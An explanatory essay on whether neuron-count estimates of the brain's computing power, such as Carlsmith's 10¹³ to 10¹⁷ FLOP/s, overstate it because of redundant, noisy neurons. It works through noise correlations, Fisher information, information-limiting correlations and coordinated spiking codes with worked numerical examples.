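# Redundant Noisy Neurons and Estimates of the Brain's Computing Power

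## How brain operations are counted, and why redundant neurons matter

Estimates of the brain's computing power give the amount of arithmetic a digital computer would have to do each second to perform the tasks a human brain performs. Researchers have used these estimates for decades to compare brains with machines, and some have used them to forecast when computers might match human abilities. Most of the estimates are based on counts of nerve cells, the connections between them, and the signals they send each second. Such estimates are too high if many of the cells do the same job. This may be the case because single nerve cells respond unreliably, and the brain may use large groups of them to represent a quantity that a computer could store as one number.

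The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, cells specialised for sending and receiving signals. Most estimates round this up to 100 billion, or 10¹¹. Every neuron maintains a voltage across its outer membrane. Signals from other neurons push this voltage up or down, and when it crosses a threshold the cell produces a spike, a brief electrical impulse that runs along a thin fibre called the axon. The axon's branches end at synapses, the junctions where one neuron acts on the next. A spike that reaches a synapse can release chemicals that shift the receiving cell's voltage by an amount that depends on the synapse's strength, or weight. A neuron's firing rate is the number of spikes it produces per second, measured in hertz (Hz).

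For computers, the unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored in a format like scientific notation. FLOP/s is the number of these operations performed per second. The V100, a graphics processor that cost about $10,000 in 2020, performs up to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

### Carlsmith's count

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Joseph Carlsmith tried to estimate how many FLOP/s would be enough for any task the brain can do. He wrote it for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation interested in when advanced AI might arrive, and consulted more than 30 experts. He compares the exercise to counting the bricks in an old bridge before building a new one. That many bricks would be enough, but a better design might need fewer.

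The method he trusts most starts from the signals between cells. What happens inside a neuron can affect the brain's performance only by changing the signals it sends to other cells. A model that reproduces the signalling of every cell should therefore reproduce what the brain can do. Such a model would use its computing power mainly on spikes through synapses, each of which is the arrival of one spike at one synapse.

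An average neuron has between 1,000 and 10,000 synapses, so 10¹¹ neurons have between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ in all. How often a spike reaches each of them is less certain. Some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, but recordings in living brains suggest that most fire at between 0.01 and 10 Hz, and even these figures may be too high, because the usual recording methods tend to pick out the busiest cells. Carlsmith gives most weight to energy. Spikes are expensive, and Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, can afford an average of about 0.16 spikes per neuron per second. With assumptions that all understate the cost of a spike, Lennie's figure rises only to 0.94. An average of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. Carlsmith settles on 0.1 to 1 Hz, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes through synapses per second. (Steven Byrnes,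 in *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, thinks the top of this range too cautious and narrows it to between 10¹³ and 10¹⁴.)

The number of FLOPs each of these events takes depends on how much detail matters. In the simplest model, a spike adds the synapse's weight to the receiving cell's voltage, which takes one FLOP. This needs no multiplication because a spike is all-or-nothing. A richer model would follow the synapse's electrical response over the 20 milliseconds or so after the spike, which Rahul Sarpeshkar estimated would take 40 FLOPs. Carlsmith uses 100 FLOPs as his upper figure, to cover Sarpeshkar's 40 and leave some room for complications that remain uncertain.

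| Step | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ |
| Spikes per second at each synapse | 0.1 | 1 |
| Spikes through synapses per second | 10¹³ | 10¹⁵ |
| FLOPs per spike through synapse | 1 | 100 |
| FLOP/s | 10¹³ | 10¹⁷ |

Carlsmith separately counts the computation neurons use to work out from their inputs when to fire. He allows between 100 and 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron, which over 10¹¹ neurons again comes to 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He guesses that learning fits into the same range and that the brain's other forms of signalling add little. Since he rounds aggressively throughout, he keeps 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for the whole brain, and thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ would be enough.

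The count depends heavily on the assumption that a synapse requires no operations while no spike arrives. Many brain simulations instead update every synapse at every time step. With steps of one millisecond, that means 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ updates a second, without counting the operations within each update.

Older estimates have the same structure. In 1989, Ralph Merkle multiplied 10¹⁵ synapses by 10 impulses a second and got 10¹⁶ operations a second. In 1998, Nick Bostrom assumed 100 signals a second at each synapse, with five bits in each signal, and got 10¹⁷. As Carlsmith points out, such figures differ mainly in the synapse counts and firing rates assumed, so their rough agreement is not independent support for the approach. All of them would be wrong if it is a mistake to count every spike at every synapse.

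### Groups of neurons as single variables

The multiplication does not depend on what the neurons are doing. If a brain had a second full set of neurons, wired exactly like the first and duplicating its work, the number of synapses and the estimate in FLOP/s would both double, but the brain could not perform any new tasks.

In an appendix, Carlsmith assigns probabilities to his ranges only for models that have a unit for every neuron and a connection for every synapse. He notes that this definition excludes any simplification that summarises a group of neurons, and he gives about a 15 per cent chance that a model that meets it would need less than 10¹³ FLOP/s. This includes the chance that neurons fire more rarely than he assumed, or that one FLOP can stand in for several spikes, but not the chance that whole groups of neurons could be merged. He thinks it very plausible that a model of every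 neuron and synapse is overkill.

Carlsmith discusses merging briefly under the heading "Neuron populations and manifolds". He observes that several popular models in neuroscience average over groups of neurons or treat a group as a redundant representation of some higher-level variable. Noise may be part of the reason, since spreading a quantity over many unreliable cells protects it from the errors of any one cell, a problem digital computers do not have. He also cites evidence that the joint activity of thousands of neighbouring neurons varies in only about ten independent ways, and an interview with the neuroscientist Markus Meister, who says that the brain uses huge numbers of neurons for the same variable (Open Philanthropy, *A conversation with Professor Markus Meister, September 24, 2019*, 2019). Carlsmith concludes that the true budget could be smaller than his estimates, "possibly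 much smaller", and that with more time he would have investigated this first. In a shorter piece published the same week, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), he lists noise, redundancy and low-dimensional activity first among the reasons why fewer than 10¹³ FLOP/s might be enough.

The passage is a few paragraphs long and gives no figure for the saving. The argument that follows it in the same chapter, about computer chips, is a separate one. A V100 has about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors and a clock that ticks 10⁹ times a second. Someone who did not understand the chip and counted one FLOP per transistor per tick would estimate its computing power at 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, about 200,000 times what it can do. The estimate is too high because a single multiplication takes many transistors, each with a different role, and not because some transistors are duplicates. Counting a brain's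 parts can overestimate its computing power for the same reason, and correcting for this would add to any saving from redundancy.

In *The Computer & the Brain*, the mathematician John von Neumann (1958) argued that the brain computes with imprecise signals. A nerve fibre, he reasoned, conveys the intensity of a stimulus by the frequency of its pulses, usually between 50 and 200 a second, which is precise to two or three decimal digits at best. He estimated that an artificial computer would need ten or twelve digits for tasks as complicated as the brain's. But a few lost or extra pulses hardly distort the brain's message, because only their average frequency matters. He thought the brain had traded precision for reliability, and described it as a system of "essentially statistical character".

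Two or three decimal digits take between seven and ten bits, and a standard floating-point number has 32, so one such number can hold more than such a fibre could convey. But the repetition in this argument is over time, in successive pulses on one fibre. Von Neumann did not assume that the many fibres in a nerve were copies of one another. He thought it plausible that correlations between their pulse trains carried additional information. If so, a single number could not replace them.

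Von Neumann also devised a way to build a reliable machine from unreliable components by using redundant copies, which Shannon (1958) describes in *Von Neumann's Contributions to Automata Theory* as the "multiplex trick". It replaces each line with a bundle of lines that together carry one yes-or-no variable, depending on whether nearly all or very few of them are active. If components fail once in 200 operations, a redundancy of 60,000 to 1 reduces the failure rate to one in 10²⁰. A machine of the brain's speed and complexity could then run for a hundred years with about one error. A computer with reliable parts would need only one line in place of each bundle, so counting the redundant machine's components would enormously overstate the work needed. Shannon says only that something like this scheme might be the basis of the brain's reliability, and no one had measured a brain to check.

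### What the discount measures

Some animals have neurons whose firing depends on the direction the head points. Suppose 100 of these neurons respond to head direction in the same way, each with its own random errors. Each neuron gives a rough indication of the heading, and together they give a better one. Neuroscientists use the term "population code" when the joint activity of many neurons represents a quantity in this way.

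The neurons are redundant to the extent that the group carries less information about the heading than the sum of what each neuron carries alone. For example, two perfectly reliable neurons might both fire when the head points anywhere to the west and stay silent when it points to the east. If all headings are equally common, each neuron alone carries one bit, the answer to one yes-or-no question, and the pair still carries only one bit. Noisy neurons are less redundant because the second helps to correct the errors of the first. Redundant neurons can therefore still be useful. An animal that lost 99 of its 100 neurons would still have some sense of its heading, but a much less accurate one.

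The discount is the factor by which an operation count falls when digital variables replace groups of neurons. If each of the 100 neurons has 1,000 incoming synapses, with one spike per second at each and one FLOP per spike, the group needs 100,000 FLOP/s by Carlsmith's method. If a computer instead stores the heading as one number, and recomputing it from the inputs takes 1,000 FLOPs, then updating it once a second needs 1,000 FLOP/s and the discount is 100. An animal that turns its head needs more frequent updates. At ten updates a second the discount is 10, and at a hundred it falls to 1, meaning no reduction, although the same number of neurons share the variable. The discount shrinks because the digital operation count rises with the update rate, while the neurons' count depends only on how many spikes arrive.

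A hundredfold reduction for redundancy across the whole brain would lower Carlsmith's range to between 10¹¹ and 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. This shift is as large as his entire allowance for complications at the synapse.

The toy case assumes how many neurons share a variable, why they share it, and how many operations are eliminated when a digital variable replaces them. Evidence would have to establish all three. These are separate questions, and an answer to one can be misleading about the others.

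The number of neurons that share a variable has to be measured by recording from them, and it may well differ from one part of the brain to another. Whether a computer could do without the extra neurons depends on why they share the variable. It could if there are many neurons only because each one is noisy. But a neuron that fires once a second is silent nearly all the time, and it takes 100 of them to produce about ten spikes in a tenth of a second, so a brain made of perfectly reliable neurons might still need all 100 to signal quickly. Or the neurons might all respond to heading but differ in their response to something else, such as how fast the animal is moving, and replacing them with a single number for heading would lose that other information.

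Even if both of those were settled, the number of operations saved would still be unknown. In the discussion under *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes argues that a programmer need not copy the brain's construction. The cortex groups roughly 100 closely interconnected neurons into a minicolumn, and he guesses that a future program might replace each minicolumn with one functional unit instead of 100 virtual neurons. He also says that nobody really knows what a minicolumn does, so nobody knows how much computation that unit would need. Another participant objects that compact systems often run more slowly. A neural network that stores a three-dimensional scene in compressed form has to use all its parameters to recover a single point, whereas a bulkier representation, such as a tree or a lookup table, finds the point in a few steps. Byrnes doubts that the brain gains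 much this way, given how much he thinks language models accomplish per operation. The objection concerns stored information rather than noisy copies, so it doesn't affect the head-direction case, but it does mean that a brain describable with few variables doesn't necessarily take few operations to run.

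## Averaging noisy neurons, and the ceiling set by shared noise

A group of 100 head-direction neurons can indicate an animal's heading more accurately than one neuron can, but the gain depends on whether the cells' errors are independent or shared.

Neuroscientists call a neuron noisy if its response varies, for whatever reason, when an experimenter repeats exactly the same stimulus. Azeredo da Silveira and Rieke (2021), in *The geometry of information coding in correlated neural populations*, point out that the variation may come from chance events in the cell's chemistry or from unrelated brain activity that reaches the cell.

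### Independent errors

Suppose N neurons respond to the heading in the same way, and each response deviates from its expected value by a random amount that has nothing to do with the other neurons' deviations. The variance, s², is the average squared deviation of one neuron, and its square root, s, is the typical size of the error. Variances of independent quantities add, so the total response of the group has a variance of Ns². Dividing the total by N gives the mean response and divides the variance by N², which leaves

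variance of the mean = s²/N

The typical error of the mean is therefore s/√N. Halving the error takes four times as many neurons, and cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many.

If a neuron fires at 10 Hz and the cells that receive its signals have 100 milliseconds to judge its rate, they receive one spike on average. Cortical neurons fire so irregularly that their spike counts roughly follow a Poisson distribution, which describes the number of independent chance events in a fixed period. The variance of a Poisson count equals its mean, so here both are 1, and the typical error is as large as the signal. The neuron is silent in more than a third of these 100-millisecond periods, and a silent period reveals little about whether the rate is 5, 10 or 20 Hz. A hundred of these neurons produce 100 spikes, give or take 10, which is an error of 10 per cent. Reducing the error to 1 per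 cent takes 10,000 neurons.

By Carlsmith's figures, 10,000 neurons have between 10⁷ and 10⁸ incoming synapses, but a computer could store the quantity those neurons represent, to the same precision, in about seven bits. The case for greatly discounting estimates of the brain's computing power is based on this difference.

In this calculation, the relative error depends only on the total number of spikes. If N neurons fire at a rate r and are read for a time T, the expected total is NrT and the relative error is 1/√(NrT). The 10,000 spikes can come from 10,000 neurons in 100 milliseconds, from 1,000 neurons in one second, or from a single neuron in about 17 minutes. An animal that has to react within a fraction of a second needs the large group. Shadlen and Newsome (1994), in *Noise, neural codes and cortical organization*, give the example of 100 neurons that each fire at 100 Hz. In 10 milliseconds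 the group produces about 100 spikes, enough to estimate the rate to within roughly 10 per cent.

Shadlen and Newsome also explain why a cortical neuron might fire so irregularly. A neuron in the monkey's visual cortex has about 3,900 synapses. One incoming spike typically moves its voltage by around half a millivolt, so 10 to 40 spikes are enough to make it fire, yet hundreds probably arrive within a few hundredths of a second. The neuron would constantly fire at its maximum rate unless inhibitory inputs, which push the voltage down, roughly balanced the excitatory ones. With this balance, the voltage wanders at random and crosses the firing threshold at unpredictable moments. In their simulation, 300 excitatory and 150 inhibitory inputs, each firing at about 100 Hz, produce an output that also averages 100 Hz but has irregular gaps between spikes.

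On this account, the timing of single spikes carries little or no information, and the brain needs groups of redundant neurons to transmit a firing rate quickly. The membrane of a cortical neuron adds up inputs over 8 to 20 milliseconds, which is too long to pick out inputs that coincide to within a millisecond. Shadlen and Newsome therefore rejected a rival view, in which a neuron fires only when particular inputs coincide that closely and its irregular spikes could carry a detailed message. Their account also assumes that the neurons in a group do not coordinate their spikes to cancel one another's errors. Such coordination would make the group more accurate than simple averaging allows.

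### Correlated errors

Nearby neurons receive many of the same inputs, so their noise is unlikely to be independent. The noise correlation, c, measures how closely two neurons' deviations from their average responses track each other when the same stimulus is repeated. It is 0 if the deviations are unrelated and 1 if they always match.

If every pair in a group has the same correlation, each pair shares a covariance of cs². The variance of the total then includes N single-neuron terms of s² and N(N − 1) pair terms of cs². Dividing by N² as before gives

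variance of the mean = s²(1 + (N − 1)c)/N

The same expression can be written as cs² + (1 − c)s²/N. The first term is the noise common to all the neurons, which averaging does not reduce. The second comes from noise private to each neuron and shrinks as the group grows.

The effective number of neurons expresses the loss as the number of independent neurons that would give the same precision. It equals N/(1 + (N − 1)c), which approaches 1/c as N grows.

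| Neurons in the group | c = 0 | c = 0.001 | c = 0.01 | c = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9.9 | 9.2 | 5.3 |
| 100 | 100 | 91 | 50 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 91 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 909 | 99 | 10 |
| Limit | none | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |

Azeredo da Silveira and Rieke give 0.1 as a typical correlation for neurons in the cortex and the retina. This correlation is weak, since one neuron's deviation accounts for only 1 per cent of the variance in another's. Yet averaging 100 such neurons reduces noise only as much as averaging about 9 independent ones, and no population of them, however large, does better than 10 independent neurons. Adding a neuron to a group of 100 or more helps less than adding a hundredth of an independent one.

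For the neurons firing at 10 Hz, a correlation of 0.1 means that a 100-millisecond reading has an error of at least 32 per cent, however many neurons are averaged. Reducing the error to 1 per cent with a finite number of neurons would require a correlation below 0.0001.

Correlation also means that multiplying the number of neurons no longer has the same effect as multiplying the reading time. If the shared noise in one tenth of a second is unrelated to that in the next, a reading that lasts ten times as long still cuts the variance to a tenth. With a correlation of 0.1, a very large group would reach an error of 1 per cent in about 100 seconds, and doubling its size would not shorten that time. In *Self-organization of nonlinearly coupled neural fluctuations into synergistic population codes*, Ma, Qi and colleagues (2023) simulate a network that stores a direction, and likewise treat its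 precision as proportional to the counting time.

When a quantity changes quickly, there is no time to measure it for longer. Mazurek and Shadlen (2002), in *Limits to the temporal fidelity of cortical spike rate signals*, simulated a group of cortical neurons to test how reliably its average firing rate could represent a changing signal. When the neurons were even weakly correlated, their individual variability carried over into the group's average.

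### A puzzle about monkeys and single neurons

Interest in shared noise grew out of experiments on perception. Neurons in the middle temporal area (MT) of a monkey's visual cortex respond to the direction of motion. Experimenters showed a monkey a cloud of dots in which only some moved together, and counted a neuron's spikes while the monkey reported the direction. They found that one neuron's spike counts were often enough to judge the direction as well as the monkey did.

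Zohary, Shadlen and Newsome (1994), in *Correlated neuronal discharge rate and its implications for psychophysical performance*, asked why the monkey was not much better than a single neuron at detecting a signal. Averaging 100 of its neurons, if they were independent, should let it detect a signal ten times weaker than one neuron can. To test for independence, they recorded from pairs of neurons simultaneously while repeating the same stimuli, and compared how far the two spike counts departed from their averages on each presentation. The correlation between these departures averaged 0.12. Their theoretical analysis showed that even this weak correlation could substantially limit what a pool of neurons can signal.

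At a correlation of 0.12, the formula gives a limit of 8.3 independent neurons. A pool of 10 neurons is equivalent to 4.8 independent ones, a pool of 50 to 7.3 and a pool of 100 to 7.8, so adding neurons beyond 100 barely helps. Error falls with the square root of this equivalent number, so even an unlimited pool would be only about 2.9 times as precise as one neuron.

This explains most of the puzzle, but a monkey no better than a single neuron would still do worse than the calculation predicts by a factor of nearly three. Less sensitive neurons in the pool, or noise added between MT and the decision, could explain the rest. The calculation also applies the average correlation from separately recorded pairs to a whole pool, assuming that every pair is equally correlated and that every neuron responds to movement in the same way. The second assumption matters more than the strength of the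 correlation.

### Neurons with different tuning

A tuning curve shows a neuron's average response at each value of a stimulus. A head-direction neuron's curve peaks at the heading the cell prefers and falls away on either side. Two neurons with similar tuning curves have a high signal correlation, because their average responses rise and fall together as the stimulus changes. Their noise correlation instead measures how their responses vary together from trial to trial when the stimulus stays the same. Experimenters can remove noise correlation from their data by shuffling, which pairs one neuron's response on one trial with the other neuron's response on a different trial of the same stimulus. Shuffling leaves both tuning curves unchanged.

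The effect of shared noise depends on how these two correlations combine. Suppose two neurons have a noise correlation of 0.5, and both fire more when the head turns slightly clockwise. The best way to detect the turn is to add their responses, but this also adds the shared noise, so the pair is worth only 1.3 independent neurons. Now suppose one neuron fires more and the other fires less by the same amount. Subtracting one response from the other is now best, and it cancels the shared noise while keeping the signal, so the pair is worth four independent neurons.

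Noise correlations therefore tend to be harmful when they have the same sign as signal correlations and helpful when the signs differ. The review *Constraints on the design of neuromorphic circuits* (Panzeri, Janotte and colleagues, 2022) reports that the harmful combination is more common in recordings from living brains, because neurons with similar tuning usually have positively correlated noise.

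To extend this to larger groups, researchers use Fisher information, a measure of how finely a stimulus can be read from neural activity. Its inverse is the smallest variance an unbiased estimate of the stimulus can have. For a single neuron, the usual linear version is the squared slope of the tuning curve divided by the variance of the response. If a neuron's expected count changes by 0.1 spikes for every degree the head turns, and the variance of the count is 1, the Fisher information is 0.01 per square degree. The best estimate from that neuron has a variance of 100 square degrees, or a typical error of 10 degrees. Fisher information adds across independent neurons, so 100 such neurons provide 1 per square degree and reduce the error to 1 degree.

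Measures other than Fisher information can be misleading. Kafashan, Jaffe and colleagues (2021) point out in *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations* that the percentage of correct judgements levels off as neurons are added even when the neurons are independent, because it cannot exceed 100. Fisher information levels off only if the neurons become redundant.

For correlated neurons, the linear Fisher information is

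I = f′ᵀ Σ⁻¹ f′

where f′ is the list of all the neurons' slopes and Σ is the table of their variances and covariances. Moosavi, Hindupur and Shimazaki (2026), in *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise*, rewrite this as a sum over patterns of activity. One pattern might be all the neurons rising together, and another might be half of them rising while the other half fall. Each pattern contributes the squared size of the signal along it, divided by the variance of the noise along it. A pattern with little noise can therefore contribute a great deal even if it contains only a small part of the signal.

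A uniform correlation c concentrates noise in a single pattern, the one in which all N neurons rise or fall together. Noise in that pattern has a variance of s²(1 + (N − 1)c), which grows with N. Noise in any pattern whose rises and falls cancel has a variance of s²(1 − c), slightly less than the s² of independent neurons. With 100 neurons and a correlation of 0.1, the two variances are 10.9s² and 0.9s².

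If all the neurons have the same slope, the whole signal lies in the noisy pattern, and the limit of 1/c applies again. If half have a positive slope and half an equal negative one, the whole signal lies outside that pattern, and the 100 neurons carry as much information as 111 independent ones. An intermediate case is probably closer to real cells. If the slopes mostly have the same sign but vary with a standard deviation of a third of their average, a tenth of the squared signal lies outside the noisy pattern. A hundred neurons then carry as much information as about 19 independent ones with the same slopes, 1,000 as much as 120, and 10,000 as much as 1,120. In large groups the correlation removes almost nine tenths of the information, but the information still grows without limit as neurons are added.

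Azeredo da Silveira and Rieke trace this idea to theoretical work in the late 1990s. Larry Abbott and Peter Dayan suggested in 1999 that correlated noise might not always be harmful, and later models, including one by Alexander Ecker and colleagues in 2011, showed cases in which it does no harm or even helps. Panzeri and colleagues explain that the more the neurons differ in their tuning and correlations, the less likely the noise is to have the same shape as the signal.

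An average noise correlation of 0.12 therefore shows that 100 neurons are as good as 10,000 only if the neurons are identical. If their tuning varies, that average alone is not enough to infer a ceiling.

### Noise that looks like the signal

Moreno-Bote and colleagues (2014), in *Information-limiting correlations*, identified the form of shared noise that imposes a ceiling however varied the neurons are. They called it differential correlation, and it is now also called information-limiting correlation. It changes the neurons' activity exactly as a small change in the stimulus would.

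If the signal that carries the head's direction to the head-direction neurons is typically off by one degree, each neuron responds correctly to the wrong heading. Panzeri, Macke and colleagues explain in *Neural population coding* (2015) that the resulting activity looks like the activity that a slightly different stimulus would produce. Cells that receive this activity cannot tell the two cases apart, and adding neurons does not help because they all respond to the same wrong heading.

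The formula for the ceiling follows from adding two variances. Let I₀ be the Fisher information the neurons would provide without this error, so that their other noise gives an estimate with a variance of 1/I₀. Let e be the variance of the error in the heading they respond to. The two errors are independent, so their variances add:

1/I = 1/I₀ + e

Rearranging gives

I = I₀/(1 + eI₀)

As the group grows, I₀ may increase without limit, but I can never exceed 1/e.

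Each neuron in the earlier example provides 0.01 per square degree. If the heading the neurons receive has an error of one degree, the ceiling is 1 per square degree.

| Neurons | Information without the shared error | Information with it | Typical error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.41° |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.91 | 1.05° |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.99 | 1.005° |

Noise of this kind can be hard to find. It gives two neurons a covariance of e times the product of their slopes, here 1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01. Since each neuron's variance is about 1, the correlation is also about 0.01, or −0.01 if their slopes have opposite signs. An experimenter who measured correlations of around 0.1, most of them harmless, would be unlikely to notice it. Moreno-Bote and colleagues expected these correlations to be very small and masked by others that do not limit information. They recommended looking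 for the correlations' effect instead, by testing how well fairly simple methods can decode the stimulus from a population.

The earlier limit of 1/c is a special case of the same formula for neurons with identical tuning, because any noise they share looks like a change in the stimulus. In a varied population, only a small part of the measured correlation may look like a change in the stimulus, so the ceiling may be much higher than an estimate based on the average correlation.

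The ceiling can also be hard to detect in a small recording. Kafashan and colleagues assume that each neuron contributes the same amount to I₀, and point out that information at first grows almost linearly with the number of neurons. In the heading example, ten neurons provide 0.091 per square degree, compared with 0.1 without a ceiling. An experimenter recording only ten neurons would probably not notice the difference.

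Moosavi and colleagues add a second condition for a ceiling. Some patterns of shared noise must grow in proportion to the number of neurons, and the share of the signal outside those patterns must also shrink fast enough as the group grows. If it doesn't, the quieter patterns keep adding information, as in the example with varied slopes, where a tenth of the signal escaped the noise. Information can also grow more and more slowly without ever reaching a limit. The theory doesn't settle which case applies to a real population. Kafashan and colleagues infer a ceiling from recordings of the mouse visual cortex, while Moosavi and colleagues infer none.

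Still, one general reason to expect ceilings is that large cortical populations often receive their information from much smaller groups of sensory neurons. *Revealing nonlinear neural decoding by analyzing choices* points out that the brain cannot have more information than it receives, so a large population fed by a small one must be highly redundant. Noise in the input passes through the same connections as the signal, so it resembles signal in the larger population's activity. If 100 sensory neurons determine the heading to within one degree, a cortical population of a million cells that depends on them alone cannot do better from the same reading, whatever its tuning curves.

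This argument shows that a ceiling exists, but not how many neurons it takes to approach it. If each cortical neuron adds a lot of private noise, a group may have to be very large before the error it inherits exceeds the private noise that remains after averaging.

### When strong correlations help

Strong shared noise can be useful even between neurons with similar tuning. Mahuas, Buffet and colleagues (2024), in *Strong, but not weak, noise correlations are beneficial for population coding*, recorded from neighbouring cells of one type in a rat's retina while showing it three films: a flickering checkerboard, drifting stripes and moving discs. They calculated how much information the responses of each pair of nearby cells gave about the film, then repeated the calculation after shuffling the trials to remove the noise correlation.

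The noise correlations were positive during all three films, but their effect on the information the cells carried differed. They generally reduced the information about the checkerboard. They could increase or reduce the information about the stripes, depending on whether the two cells tended to respond to the film together or in opposition. They increased the information about the discs, even though neighbouring cells responded to that film together, which should have made positively correlated noise harmful.

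Mahuas and colleagues explained this with an approximate rule for pairs of neurons. The information gained from a noise correlation ρₙ is proportional to ρₙ(ρₙ − ρ*), where ρ* is a threshold that rises with the signal correlation and falls as the neurons become more reliable. A positive noise correlation therefore reduces the information if it is below the threshold and increases it if it is above. For two unreliable neurons with a signal correlation of 0.25, the threshold is also about 0.25, and the loss is greatest when the noise correlation is half that. This happens because shared noise makes the sum of the two responses less accurate but their difference more accurate, and above the threshold the gain in the difference outweighs the loss in the sum.

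This comparison keeps each neuron's noise fixed, but two neurons with strongly correlated noise are less variable as a pair than two independent ones, which alone might explain the gain. Mahuas and colleagues therefore also compared pairs with the same total variability. Strong correlations still helped, but the threshold was higher, about 0.47 for a signal correlation of 0.25.

The result does not remove the ceiling found by Moreno-Bote and colleagues. Mahuas and colleagues measured Shannon information, which concerns how well responses distinguish among all the stimuli in a set, whereas Fisher information concerns small changes around one stimulus. When they simulated two neurons with information-limiting noise, strengthening that noise always lowered Fisher information, even though it eventually raised Shannon information. A system that has to detect a one-degree turn of the head is still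 subject to the 1/e limit.

Their analysis of larger populations matters more for the discount. Images contain broad features that affect many neurons and fine details that affect only a few. Noise shared by neighbours makes the broad features less accurate, but these were already well represented. It also makes the differences between neighbours less noisy, which improves the details. A group of neighbouring cells can therefore look highly redundant when an experimenter studies its average response and still carry a lot of information in the differences between cells, which a computer that kept only the average would lose.

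### What a ceiling implies for the discount

Suppose 10,000 neurons represent only the heading, and shared noise limits their accuracy to about one degree. The last 9,000 neurons improve the estimate by about 4 per cent. A computer could replace the whole group with one low-precision number. If all headings are equally common and the typical error is one degree, the neurons give between six and seven bits of information about the heading, far less than a standard 32-bit number can hold.

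Even without the ceiling, the computer could replace these neurons with one number. If the neurons were fully independent, 10,000 of them would give the heading to within a tenth of a degree, and the computer would need about three more bits to store it. The effective number of neurons measures a group's accuracy, so dividing the real number of neurons by it does not give the reduction in computation. With a correlation of 0.1, for instance, 1,000 identical neurons are as accurate as 9.9 independent ones. The ratio is about 100, but a computer that stores their common variable as one number replaces all 1,000.

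A ceiling does make it possible to save computation more crudely, by simulating fewer neurons. A model that kept only one in ten of the 10,000 heading neurons, along with their noise, would be about 4 per cent less accurate. If the neurons were independent, the same cut would more than triple its error.

But a ceiling also weakens the usual reason for merging the neurons, which is that a brain made of unreliable cells needs many of them to represent one quantity accurately. In the heading example, 900 neurons provide 90 per cent of the available information and 9,900 provide 99 per cent. A need for accuracy could plausibly explain a group of 1,000 cells, but hardly one of 100,000. Neurons use a lot of energy, so a large surplus suggests that the extra cells do something else, such as representing the animal's speed.

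The surplus could still be waste, or insurance against cell death, and a computer could do without either. Measurements of noise cannot distinguish these possibilities. They can show that extra neurons add no information about the heading, but justifying their removal from an operation count would also require showing that they add no information about anything else.

The more plausible interpretation depends on how large the group is compared with the number of neurons at which shared noise begins to dominate. For identical neurons this number is about 1/c, or roughly eight at the correlation Zohary and colleagues measured. Averaging could then explain groups of a few dozen MT neurons, but not of thousands. If the component of the noise that limits information has a correlation of only 0.001, the number is about 1,000, and averaging could explain much larger groups. A low ceiling makes the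 neurons look redundant, but it also removes the most obvious reason for the redundancy, which is averaging out noise. It is therefore weaker evidence for a discount than it first appears.

The source of the shared noise also matters. If the noise arises inside the brain, perhaps from fluctuating activity in other areas, a computer that did not reproduce the fluctuations could represent the heading more accurately than the brain without doing more computation. If the noise comes from the senses, a computer receiving the same signals would have the same error. It could reduce the error by combining successive readings, as a brain can, but more arithmetic on a single reading would not remove it.

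In that second case, a large cortical population cannot make the heading more accurate than it was on arrival. It can only protect the heading from the private noise that cortical neurons add. A digital computer adds almost no noise of its own, so it could omit the neurons that serve only this purpose and be just as accurate.

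## Codes that use many neurons better than averaging

Averaging treats the neurons in a group as copies of one another, each with its own errors. Shadlen and Newsome assumed that neurons do not time their spikes to cancel one another's errors, but later theorists have designed networks in which neurons do this. In other codes, separate groups of neurons represent the same quantity on different scales. Such codes can be much more accurate than averaging, so a brain that used them could represent each variable with fewer neurons.

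### Spikes that correct a shared error

In *Predictive Coding of Dynamical Variables in Balanced Spiking Networks*, Boerlin, Machens and Denève (2013) derived a network from the rule that a neuron should fire only if its spike makes the group's estimate more accurate.

Suppose 100 neurons represent a constant value. Each spike raises the estimate by 1 per cent of that value, and between spikes the estimate decays by about 1 per cent per millisecond. If the estimate is too low by e and a spike raises it by w, the error becomes e − w, which is smaller in size than e only if e is greater than w/2. A neuron should therefore fire when the error reaches w/2. In the network, each neuron's voltage follows this error, and the firing threshold corresponds to an error of w/2. The input raises the voltage, and every spike from any neuron in the group lowers it in all of them through fast inhibitory connections.

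The estimate falls from half a step above the true value to half a step below it. Then one neuron fires and the cycle repeats. With these numbers the group produces one spike per millisecond, an average of 10 Hz per neuron. The error never exceeds 0.5 per cent, and its typical size is 0.29 per cent (one step divided by √12). If the neurons fired independently at the same rate, the typical error would be 7.1 per cent.

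In a larger coordinated group with the same firing rates, each spike has to move the estimate by a smaller step, proportional to 1/N, where N is the number of neurons. The group's error therefore falls as 1/N, while the error of independent neurons falls as 1/√N.

| Neurons | Error if independent | Error if coordinated | Independent neurons needed to match the coordinated group |
|---|---|---|---|
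| 10 | 22% | 2.9% | 600 |
| 100 | 7.1% | 0.29% | 60,000 |
| 1,000 | 2.2% | 0.029% | 6,000,000 |

A recording from any one of these neurons would still look like noise. All the voltages rise together, and tiny differences determine which neuron reaches the threshold first. Its spike lowers the other neurons' voltages, so only one neuron in the hundred fires in each millisecond, more or less at random. A given neuron therefore fires at irregular intervals that average 100 milliseconds, much as a Poisson neuron would. If the neurons have varied connections, the model doesn't need a random element. When Boerlin and colleagues delayed a single spike by one millisecond in such a network, all the later spikes came in a different order.

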